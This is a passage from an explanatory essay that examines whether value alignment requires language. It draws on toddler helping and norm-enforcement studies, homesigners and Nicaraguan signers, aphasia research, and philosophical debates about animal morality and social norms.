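This fits the 2013 result better than one might expect. Encouragement seems to matter when children are just starting to help, and much less once they help easily. Defenders of an early inclination to help can explain this by saying that praise draws out a tendency the child already has, since nobody can teach a 13-month-old to care in a few minutes. Supporters of socialisation can say that the older children had already learned at home what the younger ones learned in the laboratory.

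Researchers still disagree about what first motivates children to help. A one-year-old may want the other person to succeed, or may just want to join in with whatever adults are doing. *Early social-cognitive development* describes young children around the world eagerly taking part in adults' chores, both on request and unprompted, which fits either motive. In 2012, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello tried to tell the motives apart by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen when a child is aroused or concerned. The children's pupils widened when they saw an adult who needed help. They narrowed again to a similar extent whether the child helped or watched somebody else help, and stayed wider when no help came. The children apparently cared more about whether the adult got help than about taking part. However, Paulus's finding that 1.5-year-olds do not favour a needy person over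 one without a need suggests that younger children may have a different motive.

Whether language is necessary is a separate question, because adults can teach without it. A parent can hold out a hand for a shoe and smile when the child brings it. If such teaching were enough, socialisation could explain all early helping, and it would still count as alignment without language. The adults in Dahl's experiment combined words with warmth, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. That would require comparing spoken encouragement with smiles and gestures alone, preferably in children who have heard or seen very little language. Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign come closest.

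### When children start to enforce rules

Around the age of three, children begin telling others how things ought to be done. Hannes Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello showed this in 2008 with invented games. A child learned a game called "daxing", which meant doing a particular action with a few objects. A puppet then said it would dax but did something else. Three-year-olds objected, often in general terms such as "No, that's not how you do it". They objected much less when the puppet made the same movement without claiming to be daxing. Two-year-olds also reacted to the mistake, but less often said what one must or may not do.

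The puppet's mistake hurt nobody and the child lost nothing by it, so the child's protest is good evidence that it understood a rule. Male cleaner fish protect their own meals when they chase, so their chases are weaker evidence of a social norm. By age three, children also defend other people's property. Vaish, Missana and Tomasello reported in 2011 that three-year-olds protested when one puppet began destroying a picture or sculpture that belonged to another. Experimenters have looked for similar interventions among chimpanzees and have not found them.

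The daxing game gives LaCroix's view some support, because the same movement was right or wrong depending on what the puppet had said it was doing. Many adult rules work like this. Taking a book from somebody's shelf is borrowing or theft depending largely on what the two people have agreed. When nothing visible distinguishes several possible rules, it is difficult to establish which one applies without language. But the experiment doesn't prove that children need language to have norms. The researchers measured protest mainly by what the children said, so a younger child who felt that the puppet had broken a rule might have had no way to express it.

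Some researchers have therefore looked for punishment that requires no speech. Hamlin and her colleagues reported in 2011 that when toddlers of about 20 months had to take a treat from one of two puppets, they tended to choose the one that had behaved badly. In 2022, Yasuhiro Kanakogi and his colleagues tested eight-month-olds with an eye tracker that made a heavy block fall on whichever character the baby looked at. After watching one character attack another, the babies looked at the attacker more often than before. Control experiments suggested that they were not just more interested in aggressive characters. If other laboratories confirm this, babies are ready to punish on others' behalf long before they can speak. But this wouldn't show that they follow a rule, since they might simply dislike the attacker.

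As their language develops, children also get better at recognising when others are mistaken, which they need to do to help someone who is looking for a toy in the wrong place. At about the age they start enforcing rules, children can talk about rules, invoke them against others and increasingly take account of what others believe. LaCroix would expect this timing, but it is weak evidence that language is responsible, because so much else changes between 18 months and three years.

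### Answers to the five questions

In the helping experiments, toddlers help one adult, usually a stranger, with an immediate goal. By age three, they uphold the rules of a game or a group, which is closer to what people mean by sharing values. Babies' preference for helpful characters, if it exists, doesn't directly help anyone else.

Concern that another person gets what they need is a reasonable explanation for why two-year-olds help. For younger children, a wish to join in is just as plausible, and encouragement adds to it. Material reward is not the main motive at 20 months.

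A child can tell what someone is trying to do from an outstretched arm, a glance or a gaze fixed on a hilltop. These signals work well when the solution is in sight. At 18 months, children need much more explicit hints to help someone who is cold or sad, and some of the most effective hints are words.

Toddlers can apply what they know to new problems, such as the spoon in the box, and some give away food when they are probably hungry. But nobody has shown that they reliably put another person's wishes first when they badly want something themselves, and their everyday grabbing of other children's toys suggests that they don't.

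Exposure to other people's language very probably contributes to toddlers' helping, though nobody knows how much. Children hear speech from birth, understand some words before they can walk, and often hear encouragement when they first try to help. A toddler who lifts the flap for a silent stranger isn't using language at that moment, but this doesn't show what a child who had never been exposed to language would do.

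## Adults who never acquired a language or have lost it

Some deaf people grow up with almost no exposure to language and still have none as adults. Other adults lose much of their language after a stroke or another brain injury (aphasia). Studying either group is a better test of the necessity claim than studying animals. A rat differs from a person in so many ways that we can learn little about the role of language from its limits. These adults have human brains and live in human communities, so there are fewer other explanations for what they can and can't do.

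Begby (2023) notes in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* that deaf children who see enough signing early in life reach the usual milestones of mental development. But at least 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, who very rarely know a sign language.

Language might contribute to alignment at three times. In childhood, conversation may help build a capacity, such as understanding that other people can be mistaken. In adulthood, people may need language to use that capacity, perhaps by reasoning silently in sentences. And at the moment of action, one person may need words to tell another what she wants. LaCroix's argument about information asymmetry is mainly about passing on information at that moment, but a creature that never developed the relevant capacities might not be able to use it.

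| | Language in childhood | Language now |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf adult who never acquired a language | Little or none | Little or none |
| Deaf adult who learned to sign late | Little or none | Yes |
| Adult with severe aphasia | Yes | Badly damaged |

If deaf adults without a language can do something, people need language neither to develop that ability nor to use it. If they can't, the cause could be the lack of language in childhood or the lack of it now. Late signers help separate the two, because a lasting difficulty in someone who now signs well suggests that the cause was the lack of language in childhood. Adults with aphasia show whether an ability that developed normally still works without language. Isolating the effect of exchanging information through language would require two fluent speakers who are not allowed to speak, sign or write to each other.

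### Living without a shared language

Deaf people who can't hear speech and never meet signers usually invent a system of gestures, called homesign, to use with their families. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four Nicaraguan homesigners, three men and one woman, who were 26 to 35 years old and had attended school for half a year on average. They mixed readily with familiar people and strangers, and had fairly typical social and working lives. But their hearing relatives and friends only partly shared the gestures and never used them with one another.

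Mature homesign systems have regular ways of forming and combining gestures, and some have a grammatical subject. If this is enough for language in LaCroix's sense, homesigners can't be counterexamples to the necessity claim. A defender of that claim could also say that homesigners have the capacity for language, since they could have learned one. But most newborns have that capacity too, so if it were enough, hardly any human would count as lacking language. It is more useful to ask how much homesigners can convey to the people they live with, which is clearly less than fluent speakers or signers can.

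The best-known account of an adult without language is *A Man Without Words* (1991) by Susan Schaller, a sign language interpreter. It describes Ildefonso, a 27-year-old deaf man from Mexico whom she met in Los Angeles in the 1970s. At first he copied her signs without realizing that they meant anything. He grasped that things have names after watching her act out lessons with an imaginary pupil. He later introduced her to deaf friends who also had no language and told one another stories in mime.

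Friendships, jobs and shared stories would be hard to maintain without some regard for what other people want, so these people's lives are indirect evidence of alignment. The evidence about moral conduct is limited and anecdotal. Schaller's book is one teacher's recollection of a man she admired, and Gagne and Coppola did not test whether homesigners share, keep bargains or help others when doing so leaves them worse off.

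### Noticing that someone is mistaken

Suppose a man knows that a matchbox contains a key, and his sister picks up the box to light the stove. He is unlikely to warn her unless he realises that she expects to find matches. The ability to recognise another person's mistaken belief is part of theory of mind, the understanding that others have thoughts and wishes of their own. Psychologists test this ability with false-belief tasks, in which participants have to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Hearing children typically start to pass these tasks at about four.

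Gagne and Coppola used a version that needed very little communication. Participants saw plates holding one, two and four cookies and pointed to the best one. Everyone chose the plate with four, then discovered that its cookies were convincing ceramic copies. In another part, participants matched tools to objects and found that a matchbox they had paired with a candle or cigarettes held a key. They then predicted what a newcomer would choose, earning a small sum for each correct answer. The newcomer was a member of the research team who pretended not to know about the tricks.

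None of the four homesigners predicted that the newcomer would fall for either trick. They expected the newcomer to choose the two real cookies and to match the matchbox with a lock. Their errors were systematic, since each time they gave the answer they knew to be right. Once the newcomer had discovered the truth, the homesigners predicted the next choice correctly.

They did well on related tasks. When a picture of a cat faced them and a picture of a cap faced the experimenter, they knew which one she saw. They also handled the "false photograph" task, in which they had to recall an earlier scene that no longer matched the present one, and trials about which sticker another person would prefer. These results suggest that understanding what someone sees or likes requires much less language than understanding that she is mistaken, whereas LaCroix claims that people understand one another's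 intent "precisely because" they can communicate linguistically.

The comparison groups make the failures harder to interpret. Six people who had helped to create Nicaraguan Sign Language as children took the same test, as did eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling. Three signers and four Spanish speakers passed with the cookies, and one signer and three Spanish speakers passed with the matchbox. If the passes were distributed at random among the 18 people, the chance that all four homesigners would fail is about 11% with the cookies and 33% with the matchbox.

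So the difference between the groups could be due to chance, although the homesigners' consistent errors are still striking. It also seems unlikely that half of the Spanish speakers, who had heard the language from birth, didn't know that people can be mistaken. The test may require something that unschooled adults seldom do, such as explicitly predicting what a stranger will do in a game. Gagne and Coppola also suggest that deaf people may expect a hearing newcomer to know the trick, because they often find that hearing people know things they have missed. They add that measuring where homesigners look might reveal an understanding that their choices do not.

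### Learning to sign, and what changed

Nicaraguan Sign Language began in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when a special education centre in Managua brought together deaf children who had no common language. The first cohort created an early form of it, which younger children later learned and developed further. The first cohort therefore grew up with many peers but only a rudimentary language.

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared eight signers from the first cohort with ten from the second. In 2001 they recorded how often each signer used signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think", when describing short videos. They also gave the signers a picture-based false-belief task. In such stories, one person typically puts an object away and leaves, and another moves it. The participant completes the story by choosing a picture of what happens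 when the first person returns.

First-cohort signers used few signs for mental states and did not show an understanding of false beliefs. The second cohort used more such signs and did better on the false-belief task, although its members were younger and had less life experience. When Pyers and Senghas retested signers in 2003, those whose language had developed had also improved at understanding false beliefs. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* therefore concludes that learning language drives this development, over and above social experience.

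The change over time is better evidence of cause than the difference between the cohorts, because each signer is compared with his or her earlier self. It also suggests that language can build the capacity after childhood. But the signers may have learned other things from the people who taught them new signs. What they learned also did not carry over to every task. When Gagne and Coppola retested five first-cohort signers on the cookie and matchbox tests after about ten years, the five did no better than before. This result makes practice an unlikely explanation for gains on such tests.

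Age at first exposure also seems to matter. In *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, Morgan and Kegl (2006) tested 22 deaf students in Bluefields. Eleven had started learning Nicaraguan Sign Language by the age of ten, and eleven between 12 and 33. In one picture, a boy fishing thinks he has caught a fish, but the reeds hide an old boot on his line. Participants chose what belonged in the boy's thought bubble. Ten of the early learners passed, compared with four of the late learners, although the two groups had been signing for a similar number of years.

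Morgan and Kegl also came close to studying a moral question. They showed the students a short wordless cartoon in which a man called Mr Koumal sees a rich woman drop a bundle of banknotes. A devil wants to keep the money, an angel considers returning it for a reward, and a beggar takes it while Mr Koumal is undecided. The students then retold the story to a fluent signer. Late learners mentioned an average of 5.6 of the eight mental states that fluent signers described, and early learners 6.6, a difference that could easily be chance. Students who had failed the false-belief test still talked about desire, doubt and decisions. They often left out that the woman didn't know she had dropped the money, or that the beggar deceived Mr Koumal.

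Someone can evidently follow a story about temptation while missing part of what makes it a story about honesty. But Morgan and Kegl counted mentions of mental states, and did not ask the students whether Mr Koumal should return the money or observe what they did with money they found.

Begby objects to drawing large conclusions from false-belief tests. Researchers use these tests as evidence about how people manage socially, so he argues that when people fail them but coordinate well in everyday life, the everyday evidence should count too. He adds that saying deaf people have a serious social impairment can stigmatise them. Morgan and Kegl's observations partly support him, since the students who failed talked daily with those who passed about what they believed, wanted and thought.

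However, people can manage well most of the time and still have a specific weakness. Families and friends may fill the gap, as Gagne and Coppola suggest, and someone who rarely meets strangers may rarely need to work out what another person doesn't know. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* also points out that deaf children with delayed language have trouble even with tests that use hardly any words, and that their vocabulary and grammar predict their results, so confusion about the instructions is an unlikely explanation. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* reviews a study of deaf young adults that fits the pattern less well. They did worse than hearing people on advanced tests, but the age at which they had learned to sign did not predict their scores. The groups also differed on the control questions,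 and the written format may have put deaf participants at a disadvantage.

Language probably helps people develop a reliable understanding of false beliefs. The evidence that they can't develop it without language is much weaker, because it rests largely on four homesigners and on tests that many language users fail.

### Losing language as an adult

People with aphasia usually had decades of ordinary conversation before their injury. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia who could barely use or understand grammar but did well on tests of causal reasoning and of understanding what other people believe. They suggested that grammar might help these abilities develop, and that the abilities can then work without it.

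*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reports many cases of people with severe damage to both vocabulary and grammar solving mathematical problems, following non-verbal instructions, reasoning about causes and working out what somebody else believes. Brain scans of healthy adults also show that the areas that respond to language are largely inactive when people think about others' mental states, and that a separate network supports this thinking.

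*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* challenges the choice of patients in the famous case studies, many of whom had lost grammar but still understood single words, so they may have kept some inner speech. Patients who could not produce meaningful language and failed to match simple words with pictures did worse at reasoning. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reports on 14 people whose language was deteriorating because of brain disease. They were worse than healthy people at following characters' false beliefs in wordless videos, and their ability to repeat sentences best predicted their scores.

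These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Areas that support language lie close to areas that support other kinds of thinking, so one injury can damage both, and a degenerative disease may spread from one to the other. When someone loses language and reasoning together, it is unclear whether one loss caused the other. A person who reasons well without language shows directly that the reasoning doesn't depend on it. The objection about inner speech still applies to patients who know many words, but it is hard to reconcile with the scans, since silent reasoning in sentences should activate the language areas.

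*Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (Watumull, 2024) argues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. The argument relies on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, which don't explain how patients reason after losing most of their language.

Fedorenko and colleagues also doubt that children need language to build these capacities. They cite evidence that the brain's systems for language and reasoning are already separate in young children. They also report that people who grew up without language can learn mathematics and reason about chains of causes, although the deprivation harms many aspects of their thinking. This is good evidence against the view that all complex thought depends on language. It doesn't settle the dispute about false beliefs, because someone can be good at arithmetic and still fail to notice what another person doesn't know.

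Fedorenko and colleagues' main thesis, that language is chiefly an efficient way of passing information between people, helps LaCroix more than it may appear to. If they are right, losing language should do most harm where one person has to act on another's wishes. Suppose a woman has severe aphasia and her daughter is clearing her house. When the daughter points to the piano and mimes carrying it away, the mother can shake her head. But she may have a more precise wish, that the piano should go to her nephew if he is still taking lessons and otherwise to the school. On Fedorenko and colleagues' account, she can still think this, but she has no easy way to communicate it.

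The daughter may still guess correctly, because she and her mother talked for 40 years before the stroke. Their alignment would then continue without much language, but it would depend on what they had already told each other. A carer who met the mother last week would know far less about her.

None of the reasoning tests above measures this. A more direct experiment would give one person a wish that depends on something absent or in the future, and ask a partner to carry it out. The pairs could include a homesigner with a brother, a person with aphasia with a spouse and then with a new carer, and two fluent speakers who may only gesture. If the fluent speakers also failed, the problem would be the difficulty of communicating the wish without words, rather than a missing capacity. Such tests would reveal more about alignment than another false-belief task, and could also show how far patience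 and mime make up for missing words.

### Answers to the five questions

Homesigners take part in the lives of families, friends and neighbours, so their behaviour probably fits other people's lasting concerns and not just a stranger's immediate goal. The same is probably true of many people with aphasia, whose attachments and commitments began long before their injury. Both conclusions are inferences from how these people live, because nobody in these studies measured how closely their actions fit other people's values.

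There is no good reason to suspect that either group cares less about others than speakers do. Concern for another person is a more natural explanation of their behavior than of a rat's or a cleaner fish's, because their brains and social lives are like those of people whose concern we take for granted. The false-belief tests don't measure concern, since a person can care deeply about someone and still misjudge what she knows.

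*What information passes, and by what signals?* Homesigners use gestures with some structure, which their families only partly understand. Many people with aphasia can still point, nod or use a few words. Gagne and Coppola led each homesigner through a series of staged experiences to convey that a newcomer had not seen the trick, which they could have told a speaker in one sentence.

Adults who never acquired a language and adults who have lost it can both handle unfamiliar problems. The homesigners' clearest difficulty was predicting what a mistaken person would do, even when they were offered money for correct predictions. The experiments never asked anyone to give something up, so it is still unknown how well either group's regard for others holds up against self-interest.

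Other people's language contributes a good deal to the value alignment these adults show. Homesigners live in households run by speakers, and when they agreed to take part in the experiment, a hearing relative who knew their gestures was there to confirm that they understood. For a person with aphasia, the most important language may be the one she used herself before the aphasia.

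## Whether these animals and children act on values

A woman who lost most of her language in a stroke can still act on values she has held for decades. It is less clear whether a rat that frees its cagemate acts on a value. Philosophers who accept the same experimental results disagree, partly because "acting on a value" can mean at least three things.

Suppose three neighbours each clear the snow from an old man's path. The first only wants to use the path himself. The second has seen the old man slip and doesn't want him to fall. The third also wants him to be safe, and she thinks neighbours ought to look after each other, so she clears the path even when she would rather stay in bed. All three show fitting conduct, because what they do suits the old man. The second and third also have a motive that tracks his good, because they help in order to keep him safe. Only the third, as described,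 endorses a value, because she judges it worth acting on.

Philosophers who require more than fitting conduct may be requiring reflection or language, and the two are easy to confuse. Mary Midgley, for example, asked whether animals' sympathy might be the raw material of morality, still needing the work of "intelligence, and especially speech". But a creature might be able to examine its motives without language, and small children talk long before they examine their motives. Only a language requirement would directly support LaCroix.

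### Stepping back from one's motives

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, sets one of the highest standards. Biologists have looked for the roots of morality in the helpful behaviour of apes. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) replies by pointing to what she calls normative self-government, the ability to do something because one thinks one ought to. This ability depends on the form of a motive as well as its content. The second and third neighbours both want the old man to be safe, but only the third acts on a thought about what she ought to do. Korsgaard can therefore accept that chimpanzees are sometimes kind and still deny that they are moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also requires agents to be able to step back from their motives and ask whether they should act on them.

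Mark Rowlands, who rejects such requirements, finds a common line of reasoning behind them that goes back to Aristotle and Kant. Hooley, in *Moral Animals?*, a review of Rowlands's book *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), explains it in roughly these steps:

1. A moral motive is one that its owner ought to embrace if it is good and resist if it is evil.
2. It makes sense to say this only if the owner has control over the motive.
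3. Agents get this control by scrutinising their motives, which means asking whether they are the right ones to act on.
4. Animals cannot scrutinise their motives.
5. So animals have no moral motives.

Language is not part of any of these steps. It would be necessary only if scrutiny required it, and the human cases give some reason to doubt that. People with severe aphasia who can still work out what others believe may also be able to ask themselves whether they are being selfish, though the studies described earlier did not test that. Conversely, a three-year-old who tells a puppet "that's not how you do it" has language and some idea of how things ought to be done, but this doesn't show that she can examine her own motives. Monkeys and dolphins can monitor their own uncertainty, a simple kind of thought about one's own thinking, but this falls well short of what Korsgaard has in mind.

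Following Aristotle, Beth Dixon argues that compassion is moral only if it includes a judgement about whether the feeling is properly directed, such as whether the other individual deserves kindness. Rats that help only rats of familiar strains presumably never consider whether a companion's strain is a good reason to help it. But this requirement, too, is for reflection rather than language.

A common objection is that such standards exclude too many people. Toddlers can't scrutinise their motives, nor can some adults with severe cognitive disabilities. Even people who can reflect often don't. In *Animal Morality*, an interview with IAI, Rowlands gives the example of someone who jumps into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, where stopping to reflect might be immoral. A Kantian can reply that the rescuer only needs to be capable of reflection, even if she doesn't reflect at the time,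 but this doesn't answer the objection about toddlers, who lack that capacity.

Another objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that Kantians confuse what gives moral demands authority over us with what it takes to act on them. Korsgaard thinks our capacity for reflection explains that authority, but it doesn't follow that someone has to reflect to be moved by another's need. Similarly, a child can add correctly without being able to prove that the method works.

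### Whether belief requires language

In *Rational Animals* (1982), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that creatures without language don't have beliefs at all. He discusses a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, and the dog barks up the oak. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson's reasons for denying this come to three main steps:

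1. An agent can want something, intend something or act for a reason only if it has beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of belief, and so understand that a belief can be false.
3. To have that concept, it must have language.

Davidson supports the second step with an example about surprise. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he realises his belief was false. If the dog notices the cat in the maple, it will run there, but Davidson would say that changing direction is not the same as recognising a mistake. For the third step, he suggests that people learn the difference between what they think and what is true by communicating with others about a world they share. He admits that he cannot prove this is the only way to learn it.

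Davidson does require language, although his argument relies on a kind of reflection, the thought that one's own beliefs might be wrong. This makes his argument the most useful of these for defending the necessity claim and the easiest to test against the human cases.

The second step of Davidson's argument has consequences that are hard to accept. Three-year-olds typically fail false-belief tests, although they can already talk and they object when a puppet breaks a rule. If they fail because they don't understand that beliefs can be false, Davidson's argument implies that they believe nothing, not even that the puppet is playing the game wrongly. The four Nicaraguan homesigners, who did not predict that a newcomer would fall for a trick, would also have had no beliefs, although they had jobs and friends. Davidson could answer that passing the tests takes more than having the concept of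 belief, or that homesign counts as language. The first answer is plausible, but if it is right, an animal that fails such a test may still have beliefs.

It seems more reasonable to treat having a belief and knowing that one has it as different abilities. The dog's behaviour depends on where it takes the cat to be, which is enough to explain why it barks at the wrong tree.

### Judging what doesn't affect oneself

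Frans de Waal, the primatologist who studied consolation and unequal rewards, emphasised how much other primates have in common with people. One of his examples was Jakie, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo whose aunt had failed to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. Jakie removed it and set it upright in front of her. De Waal thought Jakie understood what his aunt wanted and cared whether she got it.

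De Waal was nevertheless reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being. In a 2013 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, he wrote that "sentiments do not suffice" and that there is little evidence that other animals judge actions that don't affect them directly. He thought moral emotions deal with good and bad in a more abstract and disinterested way. Such a judgment requires neither language nor scrutiny of one's own motives, since a bystander could express it with a shove or an angry bark.

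Chimpanzees sometimes react like this. Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality*, describes bystanders that protest loudly and step in when another chimpanzee attacks an infant. But they may not be judging the attack. Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, reports that Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and her colleagues distinguish three levels of reaction. At the lowest, the infant's scream simply triggers an attack on whoever is nearby. At the second, the bystander understands to some extent that the infant is suffering and what caused it, and may feel something like indignation. At the highest, which the researchers find only in humans, the bystanders share their indignation and know that they share it.

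Researchers could separate the first two levels by comparing how bystanders react when an infant screams because it is being attacked and when it screams for another reason, such as a fall. Bystanders that react only to the scream should harass the nearest adult in both cases. If they object to the attack, they should leave the adult alone when the infant has fallen.

Babies' preference for helpful puppets, if it is real, is disinterested in de Waal's sense, because the babies have no personal stake in what the puppets do. But preferring a helper doesn't amount to judging that anyone acted wrongly. Three-year-olds who protest when someone plays a game wrongly give clearer evidence of such a judgement. They can already talk, but their protests don't show that such judgements require language.

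### Moral subjects

Philosophers usually distinguish moral patients, whose interests others should consider, from moral agents, whom others can hold responsible. Rowlands adds a category between them, moral subjects, which can act for moral reasons without being responsible for what they do. His case is mainly conceptual. He argues only that if an animal is moved by the right kind of emotion, it acts morally in one of the ways that people do. Pierce (2013), reviewing his book *Can Animals Be Moral?* under the same title, finds it odd that he says so little about animals themselves.

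He asks readers to imagine a man called Myshkin, who is reliably kind because he cares about other people but cannot ask himself whether his feelings are right. By the five-step argument, Myshkin has no moral motives, because he acts on feelings he cannot control.

Rowlands disputes the third step, that scrutiny provides control. Suppose a clerk finds a wallet and wants to keep it. She asks herself whether she should, and decides not to. On the traditional view, asking the question gives her control over the wish. Rowlands answers that something also moved her to decide as she did, and that she might have decided differently in other circumstances. He cites research suggesting that moral evaluations vary with people's surroundings, including whether a room smells clean. If the clerk had no control over her wish, she may have no more control over her opinion about it. Scrutinising that opinion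 would raise the same problem again. So Rowlands sees no reason to think that scrutiny gives her control that Myshkin lacks.

Hooley finds this largely convincing but doubts that control is irrelevant. An addict may understand exactly what she is doing and what will come of it, yet not be fully responsible because she can't stop. Rowlands admires his dog Hugo for holding back some of his desires when they conflict with his concern for others. Hooley suggests that such control may be common to people and many animals. If so, the third step of the argument could be wrong even if the second is right.

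That would be useful, because researchers can test self-restraint without language. The toddlers who gave away fruit just before a meal probably had to overcome some desire to eat it. In a better test, researchers would give the same child or animal the same chance to help at several levels of temptation and record the level at which it stops helping.

### Emotions that track what is good or bad

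Rowlands also has to explain how an emotion can be moral if the animal that has it can't make moral judgements. On his definition, quoted in Delon's *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (2024), an emotion is morally laden if it is about something and there is a moral claim that is true if the emotion is not misguided.

When a rat is distressed by its companion's distress, p might be "this creature's distress is bad". The rat doesn't have to think p or be able to. We use p to describe what the rat's emotion responds to, and we call the emotion misguided when p is false. For example, when a mother deer hurries towards a loudspeaker playing an infant's cries, her concern is misguided because no infant is in distress. Her concern could still be morally laden, because the definition allows for mistakes.

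Rowlands says an animal is a moral subject if it is sensitive to what makes situations good or bad, if others can assess this sensitivity as correct or incorrect, and if a reliable mechanism produces it. A single emotion isn't enough. One of his examples is a dog in Chile that dragged an unconscious dog off a busy highway. This is an anecdote, and nobody knows what the rescuer felt, but if it acted because the other dog was in danger, Rowlands would say it had a moral reason.

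This account requires neither reflection nor language, and some philosophers worry that it counts too much behavior as moral. A smoke alarm reliably responds to something bad, and ants reliably free trapped nestmates. Rowlands can exclude the alarm because it has no emotions, but ants are harder to exclude with confidence. Monsó and Andrews ask whether emotion is what makes rats help. In one set of experiments, rats with an intact amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, tended to choose an option that fed a partner as well as themselves. Rats with a damaged amygdala did not do so reliably. This suggests that emotion plays a part, although the amygdala has other functions, including a role in social cognition.

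Even if a rat has the emotion, it may not be a response to what is bad for its companion. A trapped companion's distress is bad for the companion, and its struggling is unpleasant for the rat that watches, so a feeling that reliably accompanies both could be a response to either. LaCroix finds the same ambiguity in learning from behaviour. Rats that could escape helped less, so rats seem to be motivated only partly by their companion's good.

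Monsó and Andrews point out that a mixed motive can still include care. Someone who frees a prisoner partly because she wants company may also believe that the prisoner should be free. Similarly, the rats may both want company and care about their companions.

### Responsibility and quality of will

If animals act for moral reasons, it seems that we should praise and blame them. Medieval European courts did try and punish animals, which most people now find absurd. Rowlands avoids the conclusion by arguing that an agent's motives can be good or bad even if it isn't responsible for acting on them. His example is two ten-year-old boys in England who murdered a toddler in 1993. He thinks they were too young to be fully responsible, but that it would be very strange to deny that their motives were evil.

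Delon is not persuaded by this example. A court did hold the boys responsible, and people may judge children's motives partly to teach them, which is no reason to judge animals the same way. He also thinks Rowlands faces a dilemma arising from "quality of will" theories of responsibility. On these theories, people are responsible for an action if it expresses goodwill, ill will or indifference towards others, even if they don't think of the action as right or wrong.

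The usual example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Huck deserves praise because he responds to what matters, which is that Jim is a person and his friend. If this is all that praise requires, some animals may deserve it too. Delon mentions an elephant called Grace, who tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and became distressed when she could not. By the same standard, Duane, the chimpanzee who killed Lola, may have shown ill will or indifference. So Rowlands must either accept that some animals are responsible or explain why their reasons are not moral in the full sense.

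Some philosophers choose the second option. Nomy Arpaly, who defends a quality-of-will theory, thinks a dog's mind cannot grasp or track respect for persons or even friendship. Johnson King denies that Huck deserves the praise, because he has no idea he is doing the right thing and so does it by accident. Delon replies that this objection doesn't fit well with Rowlands's account, which requires moral emotions to be reliable and not just lucky.

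Delon prefers to separate two kinds of responsibility. We may judge that an animal's conduct reflects well or badly on it without demanding that it answer to us. A dog can be brave or vicious, but it can't understand a demand for an explanation. Musschenga, by contrast, thinks we can hold people responsible even though they often act morally out of habit, because they can deliberately intervene in their habits and animals cannot.

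An agent can be aligned with somebody's values without being responsible for its actions, so this section doesn't need to settle the dispute. But quality of will still matters to alignment, because better communication can clear up a misunderstanding but does little to change indifference.

### Social norms without understanding

An animal may also act on a group's values by following its norms. To follow a norm, it has to do more than behave like everyone else. People all take shelter when it rains, but that doesn't make sheltering a norm. Musschenga starts from criteria by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought a regularity in behaviour reflects a rule if:

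1. departures from it bring criticism,
2. people generally accept a departure as a good reason for criticism, and
3. members see the rule as binding on themselves.

Musschenga drops the second criterion for animals because only language can express reasons for criticism, but he keeps the first because a gesture or a sound can express disapproval. The third criterion requires a member to accept the rule, not just fear the consequences of breaking it. This matters for cleaner fish because the females' restraint depended on the male being able to chase them.

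Evan Westra, Kristin Andrews and their colleagues leave out the third criterion too. They argue that researchers should be able to define a norm without first settling what goes on in the minds of those who follow it. They define social norms as patterns of behaviour that a community's members maintain by penalising those who depart from them or rewarding those who conform, sometimes with acceptance by the group. In one zoo, female chimpanzees had a tradition of walking with their arms crossed, which made walking less efficient. Of two females who joined the group, one soon adopted the walk and later seemed better integrated than the other. But this compares only two animals, and she may have been more sociable from the start.

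Mormon crickets are a hard case for this definition. When they swarm, they march together and eat crickets that stop, so they maintain a pattern of behaviour by penalising those that break it. Westra and colleagues accept that this is a social norm, though most people would not call it one. They think some norms arise from very simple dispositions, while others, such as the norms of human language, depend on much richer thinking.

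This use of the word is consistent, but a norm in this sense may have little to do with anyone's values. A client fish that chases a cleaner wants it to stop biting, and the chase helps to stop it. The crickets at the back of a swarm would eat the one in front of them if it stopped. This penalty keeps it marching, but the marching doesn't serve their aims, because they want the meal.

Other researchers set a higher standard, third-party punishment. Some think a social norm cannot exist without it. More cautious researchers think a norm could exist without it, but that nothing else is adequate evidence of one. Three-year-olds who protest on behalf of others meet this standard, but experiments have not shown that chimpanzees do.

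The crickets complicate this standard too. The straggler has not harmed the cricket that eats it, so the cricket could count as a third party. We hesitate to call this punishment because the cricket is just getting a meal. To exclude the cricket, we have to consider why it attacks, and a purely behavioural test was supposed to avoid such questions about psychology.

Requiring third-party punishment may also exclude some real norms. Musschenga imagines a man talking to his neighbours when a stranger climbs over the man's garden fence. Only the man shouts, but his neighbours silently approve and would do the same in his place. An observer who counted only third-party punishment would miss the norm they share.

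Andrews proposes four modest conditions for thinking in terms of "ought", none of which requires language. The animal must recognise agents, distinguish its own group from others, learn its group's traditions and respond emotionally when others keep or break them. She thinks there is good evidence that many animals meet the first three. The vervet monkeys that changed their preferred colour of corn when they joined a new group seem to meet the third, but they would have to mind when another monkey ate the wrong colour to meet the fourth.

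### Which sense alignment requires

Fitzpatrick argues that the central debate about animal morality is largely about words, because the two sides mostly agree about the evidence and about which mental capacities it supports attributing to animals. LaCroix's claim doesn't require animals to be moral, so people can discuss alignment without settling that debate, but they have to specify which of the three senses of acting on a value they mean.

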